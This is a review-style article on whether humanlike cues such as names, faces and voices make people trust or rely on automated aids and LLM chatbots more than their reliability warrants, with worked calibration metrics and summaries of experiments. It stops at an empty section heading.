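# Whether trust in humanlike automated aids tracks how reliable they are

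## Humanlike cues, automated aids and misplaced trust

An automated aid is a machine that gives advice a person can accept or reject, such as a program that marks suspicious spots on an X-ray or a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. Two such chatbots might run on the same software and get 80% of answers right, but one is a bare text box and the other has a name, Emma, and a friendly voice. Because they are equally reliable, a user has no good reason to follow Emma's advice more readily. For about thirty years, researchers have tested whether people do so anyway, first with desktop computers, then with avatars and robots, and recently with large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots. Their results are mixed.

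### Trust and reliance

The 80% figure is the aid's reliability, the share of its recommendations that are correct on a given task. Reliability depends on the task, so the same chatbot can be nearly perfect at spelling and poor at drug doses.

Trust is the user's stated or felt willingness to depend on the aid. Reliance is what the user does, such as accepting the advice or handing over the work. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, a review on which much later work builds, treated trust as an attitude. In their account, beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes an intention, and the intention becomes an action if circumstances allow. People may therefore trust a machine without relying on it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Reliance also depends on the operator's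 workload and confidence in doing the job by hand. People can also rely on a machine without trusting it much. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, list saving time and reducing workload among the influences on reliance, so a tired student may copy an answer while half doubting it. A questionnaire in which people say they trust Emma more is therefore weak evidence that they follow more of its wrong answers.

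Calibration is the match between trust or reliance and the aid's reliability. Overtrust is more trust than the aid deserves, and undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, is less. In their example of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In their example of undertrust, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. The matching errors in behaviour are overreliance, which is accepting wrong advice, and underreliance, which is rejecting correct advice. Both are common enough to offset the gains from automation. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, started from the observation that a dramatic increase in the use of automation had not brought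 a comparable improvement in performance.

People whose trust is well calibrated can still rely too much on an aid. Someone who knows that an aid is right 80% of the time will still accept some of its mistakes unless they can also tell which answers are wrong, an ability researchers call discrimination.

### The cue and the user's judgment

A humanlike cue is a designed feature that makes a system resemble a person. *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments* (2026) adopts a scheme by Xiao and colleagues that sorts such cues by whether they make a system look, talk, act or think like a human. Designers control these cues, but they don't control anthropomorphism, which is the user's attribution of human qualities to the aid.

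Jang, Lee and Song (2026) draw the same distinction in *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* and report a case where the humanlike cue failed. They had 193 Korean students hold a short scripted session with an AI counsellor. Some saw a stock photograph of a woman beside the messages, and the rest saw a faceless robotic device. The students rated the counsellor with the robot picture as more humanlike. The questionnaire may explain part of this result, though this is a guess. It asked people to rate the counsellor on scales such as fake to natural and artificial to lifelike, and a photograph of a real woman attached to a declared AI could easily strike people as fake. Still, an experimenter who puts a face on an aid cannot know whether it made the aid seem more humanlike without asking users.

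Humanlike cues have made an AI seem more human in other research, though only modestly and not in every country. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, had 2,400 people in six countries talk to versions of the same language model that differed in style. The most humanlike version had a first name and a human emoji, wrote informally at an uneven pace, and showed warmth towards the user. The plainest had a robot emoji and kept to the facts. Participants rated the most humanlike version about 0.4 points higher on a five-point scale from machine-like to humanlike. The difference was significant in Brazil, Germany and the United States but not in Egypt, India or Japan, where samples of roughly 100 people per version may have been too small to detect a small effect. Across the whole sample, participants did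 not find the most humanlike version significantly more competent or intelligent. So a cue can make an aid seem more human without making it seem more likely to be right, and this alone could keep the cue from changing how much users trust the aid's advice.

Users may also notice different cues from the ones researchers have in mind. In a companion study, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked 1,100 people in ten countries what had made a chatbot feel human or not. About a third mentioned the flow of the conversation, and more than a fifth mentioned the chatbot's response speed. Fewer than one in 200 mentioned warmth or consciousness.

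### Two theories of how people treat machines

Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University gave the best-known explanation of why a name or a voice would affect trust. Their theory of computers as social actors holds that people apply to computers the social rules they use with one another. In *Computers Are Social Actors*, Nass (1992) reported that even people with computer experience applied such rules to machines, for example by treating praise of others as more valid than praise of oneself. People were also polite to computers, rating a computer's performance more kindly when it asked for the rating itself than when a different computer asked.

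In *Can computers be teammates?*, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) asked 56 students to rank items by their value for surviving in a desert, compare notes with a computer, and rank them again. The computer had no face or voice. Its ranking always differed from the student's own by the same formula, and its comments were the same for everyone. Telling students that they and the computer formed the "blue team" had no effect, but those told that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer moved their rankings further towards the computer's and thought its information better and friendlier. Nass and colleagues attributed the shift to team feeling, though a shared grade also gives people a practical reason to agree with their partner. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that reliance can change without any change in reliability than that social rules caused the change.

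In the 1992 talk, Nass's group described people's social behaviour towards computers as anthropomorphism. But in *Machines and Mindlessness* (2000), Nass and Moon held that anthropomorphism could not explain the results, and that people apply overlearned social rules to computers out of habit, without thinking. If Nass and Moon were right, a user might treat Emma like a helpful colleague and sincerely deny seeing anything human in it.

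The rival theory is the unique-agent hypothesis, which holds that people treat machines as a distinct kind of agent with its own standards. It centres on the "perfect automation schema", an expectation that machines make almost no errors. Rieger, Roesler and Manzey (2022), in *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues*, give the usual reasoning that people forgive a human adviser's mistakes because they know humans make them. On this view, people expect a machine to work perfectly, so they trust it more at the start, but after a failure they trust it less than they would a human.

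On a strict reading of the social theory, even bare text triggers social rules, so people already respond socially to the text box, and Emma's name and voice add little. On a looser reading, more humanlike machines draw stronger social responses. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* provides some support for the looser reading. People blamed a humanlike superior more than a humanlike subordinate, as they would an employer and an employee, but made no such distinction between computer-like teammates. On this reading, users show Emma goodwill, which it deserves if it is reliable. If it is unreliable, they still show it the patience they would show a well-meaning colleague, and go on taking its advice longer than they should. The theory does not settle how much longer, since people lose faith in incompetent colleagues too.

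The unique-agent hypothesis predicts that users will trust the text box highly at first, then lose trust sharply once errors appear. The same applies to Emma if users still class it as a machine. If its name and voice stop them from doing so, they will expect less of it from the start and react less when it fails. They would then trust a reliable Emma no more than a reliable text box, and perhaps less, but would trust an unreliable Emma more than an unreliable text box. In *Almost Human*, de Visser, Monfort and colleagues (2016) proposed that the degree of humanlikeness reconciles the two theories. If the humanlike cues work, both predict that users will be too patient with an unreliable humanlike aid, and the theories differ mainly over a reliable one.

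The underlying assumptions are less well supported than their popularity suggests. In *Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions* (Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues, 2022), people lent real money over five rounds to a human or robot partner who ran a maze to earn a return. In rounds three and four, the partner let them down through incompetence, selfishness or a broken promise. The damage to trust did not differ between human and robot partners, which is consistent with the social theory. But only 44 people took part, spread over six conditions, so the study would miss all but large differences.

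Rieger and colleagues had far more participants, over 800 in three experiments on loans, X-rays and a chemical plant. They presented the adviser as a human expert, an AI or a conventional decision-support program. In all three experiments people trusted the human most, and one glaring error did not reduce trust in the machines more than trust in the human. People also underrated good advice. In the X-ray task they put the adviser's reliability at 77% on average, when it was at least 90%. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite preference in conversations about reasoning questions, where people went along with LLM advisers 83% of the time and with human ones 65%. The human advisers there were fellow participants rather than experts. Whether people hold machines to a higher standard than humans seems to depend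 a good deal on which humans the machines are compared with. *Quantifying Calibration* (Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues, 2025) still describes the choice between the two theories as an ongoing debate.

### Three claims about humanlike aids

The most familiar worry about humanlike cues is that they increase reliance on bad advice, but they can also increase reliance on good advice. Suppose users accept 60 of the text box's 100 recommendations and 90 of Emma's, and cannot tell which are right. If both aids are 80% reliable, users accept 18 wrong answers from Emma and 12 from the text box, but they also accept 72 right answers from Emma and 48 from the text box. If both are only 40% reliable, users accept 18 more wrong answers from Emma than from the text box and only 12 more right ones. The same increase in acceptance can therefore help or harm, depending on how reliable the aid is and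 how well users would do alone. This is a reason to use a crossed design, an experiment that varies humanlikeness and reliability independently.

A different claim is that humanlike cues reduce sensitivity to reliability, which is how much more people rely on a more reliable aid than on a less reliable one. In the previous example, sensitivity is zero for both assistants because users accept the same share of advice whatever its quality. If users instead accepted 85 recommendations from a good text box and 45 from a poor one, but 85 from a good Emma and 70 from a poor one, the cue would have reduced sensitivity by raising reliance only on the poor aid. Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024), in *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, conclude from earlier work that people are more forgiving after an error when the system seems humanlike, which would reduce sensitivity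 in this way.

A claim that counters both worries is that humanlike cues can improve calibration, either by carrying information or by keeping users engaged enough to notice mistakes. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* describes an experiment in which drivers' trust became better calibrated when a shrugging cartoon figure told them that their semi-automated car was uncertain. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) notes that seeing a machine as human can increase engagement but can also produce overtrust. More engagement need not bring more trust, however. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that people sent more messages to their humanlike chatbot but entrusted no more to it in a game with real stakes. This finding does not establish whether exchanging more messages helps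 people catch errors.

These claims matter most for assistants that, like today's, are usually right but sometimes wrong. An assistant that is right 95% of the time gives its user few mistakes to learn from, and the user may not recognise them. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that language models state fabrications in the same fluent and often confident prose as facts. Jones and colleagues show how much users then depend on feedback, meaning being told after a decision whether the advice was correct. Their participants discussed five questions with an LLM that had argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the consistently right adviser persuaded them 67% of the time and the consistently wrong one 21%. Without feedback, the consistently wrong adviser still persuaded them 48% of the time, and the consistently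 right one did no better, at 38%. Someone asking a chatbot about a drug or a contract usually gets no such feedback, and has little to go on besides the assistant's manner and the plausibility of the answer.

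## How to measure whether trust tracks reliability

The claim that users' trust in the chatbot Emma is well calibrated could mean three things. It could mean that users accept about as much of Emma's advice as they should, which is a claim about their overall level of reliance. It could mean that they rely on Emma more than on a worse chatbot, which is sensitivity to reliability. Or it could mean that they can tell Emma's right answers from its wrong ones, which is discrimination. Users can do well on one of these measures and badly on the others.

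Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, give the example of an AI that is right about seven of ten yes-or-no decisions and a person who accepts seven of its recommendations. If the person accepts the seven right ones, all ten decisions are correct. If the person accepts all three wrong ones and only four of the right ones, four decisions are correct. Picking the seven at random would average 58% correct, less than the 70% from accepting everything. So accepting 70% of the advice from a 70% reliable aid is a mistake unless the person has some idea which advice is wrong, even though it sounds like good calibration.

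### Accepting right and wrong advice

As probabilities, overreliance is P(accept | wrong), the share of wrong advice that people accept, and underreliance is P(reject | right).

In an invented example, each question has two possible answers, so anyone who rejects a wrong recommendation gets the right answer. With a plain aid, people accept 90% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice. With a humanlike aid, they accept 95% and 60%. The humanlike cue has cut underreliance from 10% to 5% and raised overreliance from 40% to 60%.

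Whether this leaves people better off depends on how often the aid is right. If r is the aid's reliability, h the share of right advice that people accept and f the share of wrong advice that they accept, then

final accuracy = r·h + (1 − r)(1 − f)

The first term is the right advice they accept, and the second is the wrong advice they reject.

| Aid's reliability | Final accuracy, plain aid | Final accuracy, humanlike aid |
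|---|---|---|
| 90% | 87% | 89.5% |
| 80% | 84% | 84% |
| 60% | 78% | 73% |

The cue makes people accept 5 points more of the right advice and 20 points more of the wrong advice. It therefore pays only if right advice is more than four times as common as wrong advice, which means a reliability above 80%. (This assumes that h and f stay the same whatever the reliability. Real users might grow warier of the worse aid.)

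The cue may have made people worse at telling right advice from wrong, or just readier to accept anything. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates the two. It measures discrimination as

d′ = z(P(accept | right)) − z(P(accept | wrong))

where z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. A d′ of 0 means that people accept right and wrong advice equally often. In the invented example, d′ is 1.28 − (−0.25) = 1.53 for the plain aid and 1.64 − 0.25 = 1.39 for the humanlike one, so discrimination gets slightly worse.

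*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pairs d′ with a measure of response bias, c, which is minus half the sum of the same two z values. A more negative c means that people more readily accept advice of any quality. In the example, c falls from −0.51 to −0.95, a much bigger change than the one in d′, so the cue mainly made people more accepting of advice.

The size of the drop in discrimination depends on the scale, though. The gap between h and f shrinks by 30%, from 50 percentage points to 35, while d′ shrinks by only 9%, because the z scale stretches differences near 100% and so makes the step from 90% to 95% a large one. Small differences in d′ between two aids therefore don't mean much on their own.

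Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found a similar pattern in real data, although the feature they tested was not humanlike. They had 240 people judge used-car prices with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only its overall verdict, while others also saw its separate conclusions from the photographs and the specifications. The extra display raised acceptance of right advice from 69.8% to 74.7%, and of wrong advice from 58.1% to 64.2%. By the formula above, d′ was about 0.3 with or without the extra display. Final accuracy rose by about two points, which was not statistically significant. On these figures, it would have fallen if the AI had been right less than about 55% of the time.

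The display changed people's behaviour only when the two separate assessments agreed, even though the AI was right just as often when they disagreed. People mistook the agreement for a sign of quality, and researchers worry that people make the same mistake with a friendly voice.

### Agreement without reliance

Acceptance rates are a seriously flawed measure of reliance because they include agreement that would have happened without the aid. Someone who ignores an aid and gets 80% of two-choice questions right alone will still agree with 80% of its right advice and 20% of its wrong advice, if their mistakes are unrelated to the aid's. This gives a d′ of 1.68, which is higher than for either aid in the invented example.

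Experimenters usually ask people for an answer, show them the aid's advice, and then let them change their answer. They can then look only at the cases where the aid disagreed with the person's first answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of reliance on AI and found that 20 used this two-step procedure. The studies differed in what they counted as overreliance. Ten used a scheme that includes cases where a person independently makes the same mistake as the aid and keeps that answer after seeing the advice. Another ten used a scheme that excludes these cases because the advice didn't change the person's answer. Two experiments can therefore report different rates of overreliance for the same behaviour.

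The two-step procedure also has drawbacks. As Schoeffer and colleagues point out, people in real jobs often see the advice before they have formed a view, and someone who has already committed to an answer may cling to it.

People do seem to stick to their own answers. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets, with over 41,000 judgments on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When the AI contradicted people, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. These rates give a d′ of only about 0.4. They also show a strong reluctance to take advice, although the AI systems were right 77% of the time. A humanlike cue that simply made people more willing to switch might therefore have helped them.

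### When accepting everything is right

In the invented example, people who used the 90% reliable aid got 87% right with the plain version and 89.5% right with the humanlike one. They would have got 90% right if they had accepted every recommendation. For every 100 recommendations from the plain aid, they caught six errors but rejected nine right answers. Yet someone who accepted everything would have the worst possible overreliance score, 100%.

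*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) considers a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure and follows the AI, and the AI turns out to be wrong, the decision was inappropriate under the usual definition. Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance and prefer to grade the strategy. In their view, people should accept advice when they can expect the aid to do better than they would. That expectation depends on what they know about the case. For example, an experienced photographer leaves a camera's automatic exposure on most of the time but overrides it in snow, where it tends to fail.

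To judge how well a user relies on an aid, we need to know how accurate the user would be without it. In one of Berger and colleagues' datasets, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone, and the AI was right 87% of the time, so they would have gained by taking more of its advice. In another, which involved judging whether book reviews were positive or negative, people were right 88% of the time alone and the AI 84%, so accepting more advice could easily have made them less accurate.

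When there are more than two options, some people who can always tell whether an AI is right still do badly. Fok imagines two such people sorting images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right 10% of the time. Alone, one is 80% accurate and the other 50%. With the AI, they reach only 82% and 55%, because knowing that an answer is wrong doesn't tell them which one is right.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, compare participants' actual score with two benchmarks. The first is the score an ideally rational user would get from the same information. The second is the best score anyone could get while accepting advice that contradicted their own judgment as often as the participants did. The gap between the two benchmarks is the loss from accepting too much or too little advice overall. The gap between the second benchmark and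 the participants' actual score is the loss from accepting advice on the wrong items. Because losses are measured in points, deviations from the rational strategy count only as much as they lower the score. If the person and the aid are both guessing, for instance, it makes no difference how much advice the person takes.

Guo and colleagues wanted to resolve a contradiction that the usual definitions produce, which the humanlike aid in the invented example illustrates. When the aid is 90% reliable, people make 10.5 mistakes per 100 questions, six from accepting wrong advice and 4.5 from rejecting right advice. A researcher who compared the two counts would blame overreliance and might try to make people more sceptical. But people would make only ten mistakes if they accepted all the advice, and fewer still if they rejected only the advice that looked most clearly wrong.

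### Sensitivity to reliability

The smallest crossed design is a 2×2 experiment that tests a plain aid and a humanlike aid, each at two levels of reliability. The next table shows two possible results. Its figures, also invented, are the share of all advice that people accept.

| | 90% reliable | 60% reliable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain aid | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| Humanlike aid, if the cue only raises reliance | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
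| Humanlike aid, if the cue also blunts sensitivity | 85% | 65% | 20 points |

In both results the cue raises average acceptance by ten points, from 65% to 75%. This average difference, called a main effect, is the same whether or not the cue blunts people's sensitivity to reliability. Blunting appears only in the interaction, which is how much the cue narrows the gap in acceptance between good and poor aids (30 − 20 = 10 points). A cue could even blunt sensitivity with no main effect, if people accepted 75% of the advice from a good humanlike aid and 55% from a poor one, which still averages 65%.

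Interactions are much harder to detect than main effects. The main effect compares two averages, each based on half of the participants. The interaction compares two differences, each measured within half of the participants, so its margin of error is twice as large. Because the margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, detecting an interaction as large as the main effect takes four times as many participants, and detecting an interaction half that size takes sixteen times as many.

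For the table above, suppose acceptance rates vary between people with a standard deviation of 20 points and each person uses only one aid. A study would then need about 125 people for an 80% chance of detecting the ten-point main effect, about 500 for the ten-point interaction, and about 2,000 for a five-point interaction.

Few experiments are that large. In *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) reviewed 96 papers on attempts to calibrate people's trust. The laboratory studies had 72 participants on average and the online studies had 232. A nonsignificant interaction in a study of this size is weak evidence that a cue leaves sensitivity intact. Even the used-car experiment, with 60 people in each of four groups, could reliably detect only main effects on accuracy of 3.7 points or more. By the arithmetic above, an interaction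 would have had to reach about 7.4 points. Mishra and colleagues observed an interaction of 1.6 points between their display and a set of written explanations, and detecting an effect that small would take roughly 5,000 people.

Having each person use both a reliable and an unreliable aid gives a better measure, because some people are more trusting than others and this design cancels out that difference. The drawback is that experience with one aid may affect how people treat the next. In about half of the papers that Wischnewski and colleagues reviewed, each person experienced only one condition.

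A significant interaction can also mislead. If people already accept 95% of a reliable aid's advice, a humanlike cue can raise acceptance by at most five points, but it could raise acceptance of a poor aid by much more. The gap in acceptance between the two aids would then narrow even if the cue had no effect on how well people judged their reliability.

Acceptance can also follow reliability when users have no opinion of the aid. In the first invented example, people accept 85% of all advice from the plain aid when it is 90% reliable, and 70% when it is 60% reliable. Acceptance falls because the less reliable aid gives them more bad advice to reject, not because they have become warier. With the humanlike aid, the same calculation gives 91.5% and 81%, so sensitivity falls from 15 points to 10.5 purely because people are worse at spotting individual errors. To distinguish differences in spotting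 errors from changes in how people see the aid as a whole, researchers need to report acceptance of right and wrong advice separately at each level of reliability.

### Stated trust and behaviour

Many studies measure trust with questionnaires. Wischnewski and colleagues excluded studies from their review if they only showed trust rising or falling, because nobody can judge whether such a change is warranted without knowing how good the system is. Among the studies they kept, the most common test of calibration was whether people trusted a highly reliable system more than an unreliable one. Because this test is relative, people could pass it and still trust both systems far too much.

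Other researchers correlate trust with reliability as reliability changes, but people who overreact to every change could also produce a strong correlation. A more direct approach, used in 18 of the papers, is to work out how an ideal user would behave and measure how far people depart from that, for example by counting how many images they hand over to an aid. Even then, people may hand over work to save effort rather than because they trust the aid.

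*Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) reports an experiment in which participants' behaviour did not match their stated trust. Participants judged whether images made of blue and orange squares, in a ratio of 51 to 49, were more blue or more orange. They gave an answer, saw an aid's recommendation, and could then change their answer. Over six blocks of 50 trials, the aid's reliability rose from 50% (chance) to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Every ten trials, participants rated how far they could trust the aid. Holland and colleagues analysed data from 80 of the 139 people they recruited, excluding those whose own answers were little better than guesses.

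Stated trust did not differ significantly between the groups or change significantly over time in either. But participants' dependence on the aid, meaning how often they switched to its answer when it disagreed with them, tended to rise as the aid improved and fall as it got worse. The two trends differed significantly from each other (p < .001), but neither was significant alone. Dependence changed by only about two or three percentage points per block, while reliability changed by ten. In an earlier experiment by Rittenberg and colleagues with a similar design, stated trust fell in both groups even though people's performance followed the aid's reliability.

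Holland and colleagues did not separate switches to right advice from switches to wrong advice, so their results fit two explanations. People may have noticed the aid's quality without reporting it. Or they may have felt less sure of their answers when they were wrong. A perfect aid contradicts people only when they are wrong, while a coin toss contradicts them just as often when they are right, so people would then switch more often with the better aid even if they never noticed it was better. Under either explanation, a researcher who used only the questionnaire would have concluded that reliability made no difference to people, and would have missed a change in what they did.

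Reliance on language models is even harder to measure, because the formulas above apply only when a recommendation is either right or wrong and the user either accepts or rejects it. A chatbot may argue for both options, or reach the right answer by bad reasoning. Ibrahim and colleagues ask whether someone who agrees with a model's argument but does not follow its recommendation has relied on it. When the answer is a number, researchers can use the weight of advice, which is how far people move from their own first estimate towards the aid's. For essays or code, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the model's output ends up in the user's final version. They also suggest planting errors in a model's answers and recording how often people rely on those errors. The experimenter then knows which advice is wrong and can use the formulas again, but only for the parts of a conversation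 that have a right answer.

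## Whether humanlike cues raise reliance when reliability stays the same

If a voice assistant named Emma and a text box are both right 80% of the time and people follow Emma more, the extra reliance must come from the name and the voice. Experimenters have made this comparison with photographs, robots, synthetic voices and panels of chatbots. Humanlike cues often improve people's ratings of an aid slightly. Their effect on whether people take its advice is smaller and less consistent, and in one experiment people followed a humanlike agent less than a robotic one.

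### Faces on decision aids

In a 2007 meta-analysis, Yee and colleagues pooled the results of 25 studies of interfaces with humanlike faces. Carter, Loft and Visser summarise it in *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*. Whether an interface had a face explained about 2% of the variation in ratings such as liking and trust (R² = .02). With an effect that size, a randomly chosen person who saw a face would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the face made no difference. Making the face more realistic improved ratings by even less and did not change behaviour.

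How much a face affects behaviour is less clear. Carter and colleagues again put the effect at 2% of the variance, but Pak, Fink and colleagues (2012), in *Decision support aids with anthropomorphic characteristics influence trust and performance*, cite a correlation of .09 from the same meta-analysis, which is less than 1%. The behavioural measures also included task performance, which can stay the same even when people accept much more advice.

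Pak and colleagues found a larger effect in their own experiment. They recruited 45 students and 45 people aged 64 to 83, none of them diabetic, to answer 30 questions about managing diabetes. A third had no aid. The others had a smartphone app that suggested one of four answers and was right on 20 of the 30 questions. Some saw a picture of gears beside the suggestion, and others a photograph of a smiling doctor. They could agree, disagree, or take a 30-second penalty to look at the alternatives first. After each question they learned the right answer.

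Students gave the doctor version 5.4 out of 7 for trust and the gears version 4.5. Older people gave them 5.1 and 5.2, which were not significantly different. But the photograph increased reliance in both age groups, even though older people did not report more trust. Pak and colleagues scored each response from 1 (disagreeing immediately) to 4 (agreeing immediately), with responses made after looking at the alternatives scored in between. The photograph raised the average from about 3.0 to 3.3 among students and from 3.1 to 3.3 among older people. Carter and colleagues describe the effect on reliance as limited to younger people, but Pak and colleagues found no age difference in it.

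The score does not separate right advice from wrong advice, so it can't show whether the photograph caused overreliance. The photograph doesn't seem to have hurt accuracy much. People got about 65% of questions right with the doctor and 63% with the gears, not a significant difference, and about 50% with no aid. Agreeing with every suggestion would have scored 67%, so these people had good reason to follow the app. However, there were only about 15 people for each combination of age and aid, and a photograph of a doctor suggests medical expertise as well as humanity. A photograph of someone in a nonmedical job would have better isolated the effect of human appearance.

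In *Simple manipulations of anthropomorphism fail to induce perceptions of humanness*, Cockram, Bartlett and McCarley (2023) asked participants to judge whether a hypothetical nuclear reactor was safe or in danger, both alone and with an aid that was right 93% of the time. Versions of the aid with more humanlike cues did not increase trust or improve people's performance with it, but there was also no evidence that people saw these versions as more human. The experiment therefore provides some evidence about how hard it is to make an aid seem human, but little about how people respond to an aid that does.

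### Robots and panels of advisers

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested a robot's advice in a simulation of drone warfare. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, with symbols marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say whether it had been marked as an enemy or a civilian. The robot agreed or disagreed, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot disagreed at random in half of the rounds. Participants did not know this and could not discover it, because they never learned which answers were right.

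In the first experiment, 135 people worked with a life-size humanoid robot that was either in the room or projected on a screen. They rated the robot in the room as slightly more intelligent (4.1 against 3.9 out of 5), but its presence did not affect how often they reversed their answer when the robot disagreed with them. Across both versions, they did so in 58% of disagreements.

The second experiment tested three virtual robots with 423 online participants: a humanoid that gestured and commented on the participant's choices, a camera-equipped machine that made the same comments, and the same machine showing its verdicts as text. People gave in to the robots in 67.9%, 68.9% and 65.1% of disagreements respectively. Holbrook and colleagues report a modest but statistically significant effect of humanlikeness, but their test also includes the rounds in which the robot agreed, when almost nobody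 changed their answer. Each robot disagreed with participants roughly 850 times, so the 2.8-point gap between the humanoid and the text machine has a margin of error of at least 4.5 points and could easily be due to chance.

Giving in to the robot lowered participants' accuracy from 65% before they heard from it to 41% after it disagreed. Because they were right 65% of the time at first, a random objection was nearly twice as likely to challenge a right answer as a wrong one. This is severe overreliance, but it occurred with all three robots, and humanlike cues can account for very little of it.

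In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave people three AI advisers at once, each 70% accurate. Participants read 50 short profiles and predicted one of three things: whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed-dater would want to meet their partner again. They answered, read each adviser's prediction and reasons, and answered again. For 88 people the advisers had names, photographs of faces and a conversational tone, and for 89 they had none of these. A separate check confirmed that the cues worked, as people found the humanlike advisers' way of speaking more human and were more likely to sense emotions or a personality in them.

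The cues made no significant difference to reliance or accuracy. When the majority of the panel disagreed with them, people switched to its answer this often:

| Task | Plain advisers | Humanlike advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 64% | 63% |
| Reoffending | 40% | 41% |
| Dating | 45% | 52% |

Averaged over the three tasks, people switched about two points more often with the humanlike panel, with a margin of error of about seven points. The study rules out a large average effect, but not a shift of five points in either direction. Tsuchiya and Baba also took their plain-adviser group from an earlier study instead of assigning people to the two groups at random, which makes small differences harder to interpret.

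The ratings hardly changed either. Of 30 comparisons (ten questions in each of three tasks), two were significant, and chance would produce one or two. In those two, people with the humanlike panel felt more in charge of their decisions about income and thought the AI more useful for saving effort on the dating task. Some participants may still have felt social pressure, as one complained that an adviser called William "felt a bit pushy".

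### Voices and first-person speech

Much of the early evidence on language models comes from ratings. In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) had 2,165 American adults ask a simulated language model 20 scripted questions about health, medications, careers, travel and cooking. Everyone got the same answers, but some people only read them, while others also heard them in a synthetic female voice. The answers began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found".

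People who heard the voice rated the answers as more accurate, but they did not rate the system as more trustworthy overall and were no less likely to say they would check its answers elsewhere. The word "I" did not make the system seem more human. It made answers about medications seem more accurate and less risky, but had the opposite effect on answers about careers. Cohn and colleagues collected more than 43,000 ratings of accuracy, enough for very small differences to reach statistical significance, so these effects may be too small to matter.

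People who saw the system as more human trusted it more. But the humanlikeness scale included a rating of the system's competence, so the questionnaire itself produces some of this link. Perceived accuracy is probably closer to reliance than liking is, but it is still an opinion, and nobody had to act on the answers.

In *Trust Me on This One* (Schreuter, van der Putten and Lamers, 2021), participants took a general knowledge quiz with an assistant that used text, a robotic voice or a human voice, and they could change their answers after its hints. They changed their answers more often with the human voice than with text. In the thesis behind the paper, Schreuter found no significant difference between the two voices, so hearing any voice may matter more than how human it sounds.

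Only some of the assistant's hints pointed towards the right answer, so a count of changed answers mixes corrections with mistakes. In one example from the appendix to *Trust Me on This One*, people had to say how many rings are on the Olympic flag, which has five. The assistant told them that the rings represent the continents and that there are seven continents.

Four experiments at Georgia Tech seem to suggest that humanlike cues lower reliance. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) summarizes the lesson for situations where safety and compliance matter as "robotic beats relatable", but the underlying dissertation, *Challenging the Benefit of Anthropomorphism on Human-AI Collaboration with AI Voice Agents* (Scott-Sharoni, 2025), reports less uniform results. In the first experiment, which used trivia questions, people who rated the voice agent as more humanlike changed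 their answers to match it less often, even though the more humanlike agent was more likable. Because this is a correlation with people's impressions, something else could explain it. For instance, people who know a lot of trivia have less reason to change their answers and may also judge the agent differently.

The second experiment directly compared a humanlike agent with a robotic one, using moral questions such as what to do when a restaurant undercharges you. People followed the humanlike agent less, whether or not its position was moral. This is better evidence that humanlike cues reduced the agent's influence, but reliability has no clear meaning for questions without an agreed answer. In the third experiment, people received no advice and instead played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate than if both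 betray. They cooperated less with the humanlike agent and retaliated against it even when this lowered their own score. In the fourth, a simulated ride in a self-driving car, compliance depended on the agent, the driving style and the situation, and neither agent had a consistent advantage.

The trivia and driving experiments come closest to testing ordinary advice, and neither shows that people generally obey robotic aids more. Scott-Sharoni's results repeatedly show that people can prefer an agent without following it more.

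### Why ratings and behaviour come apart

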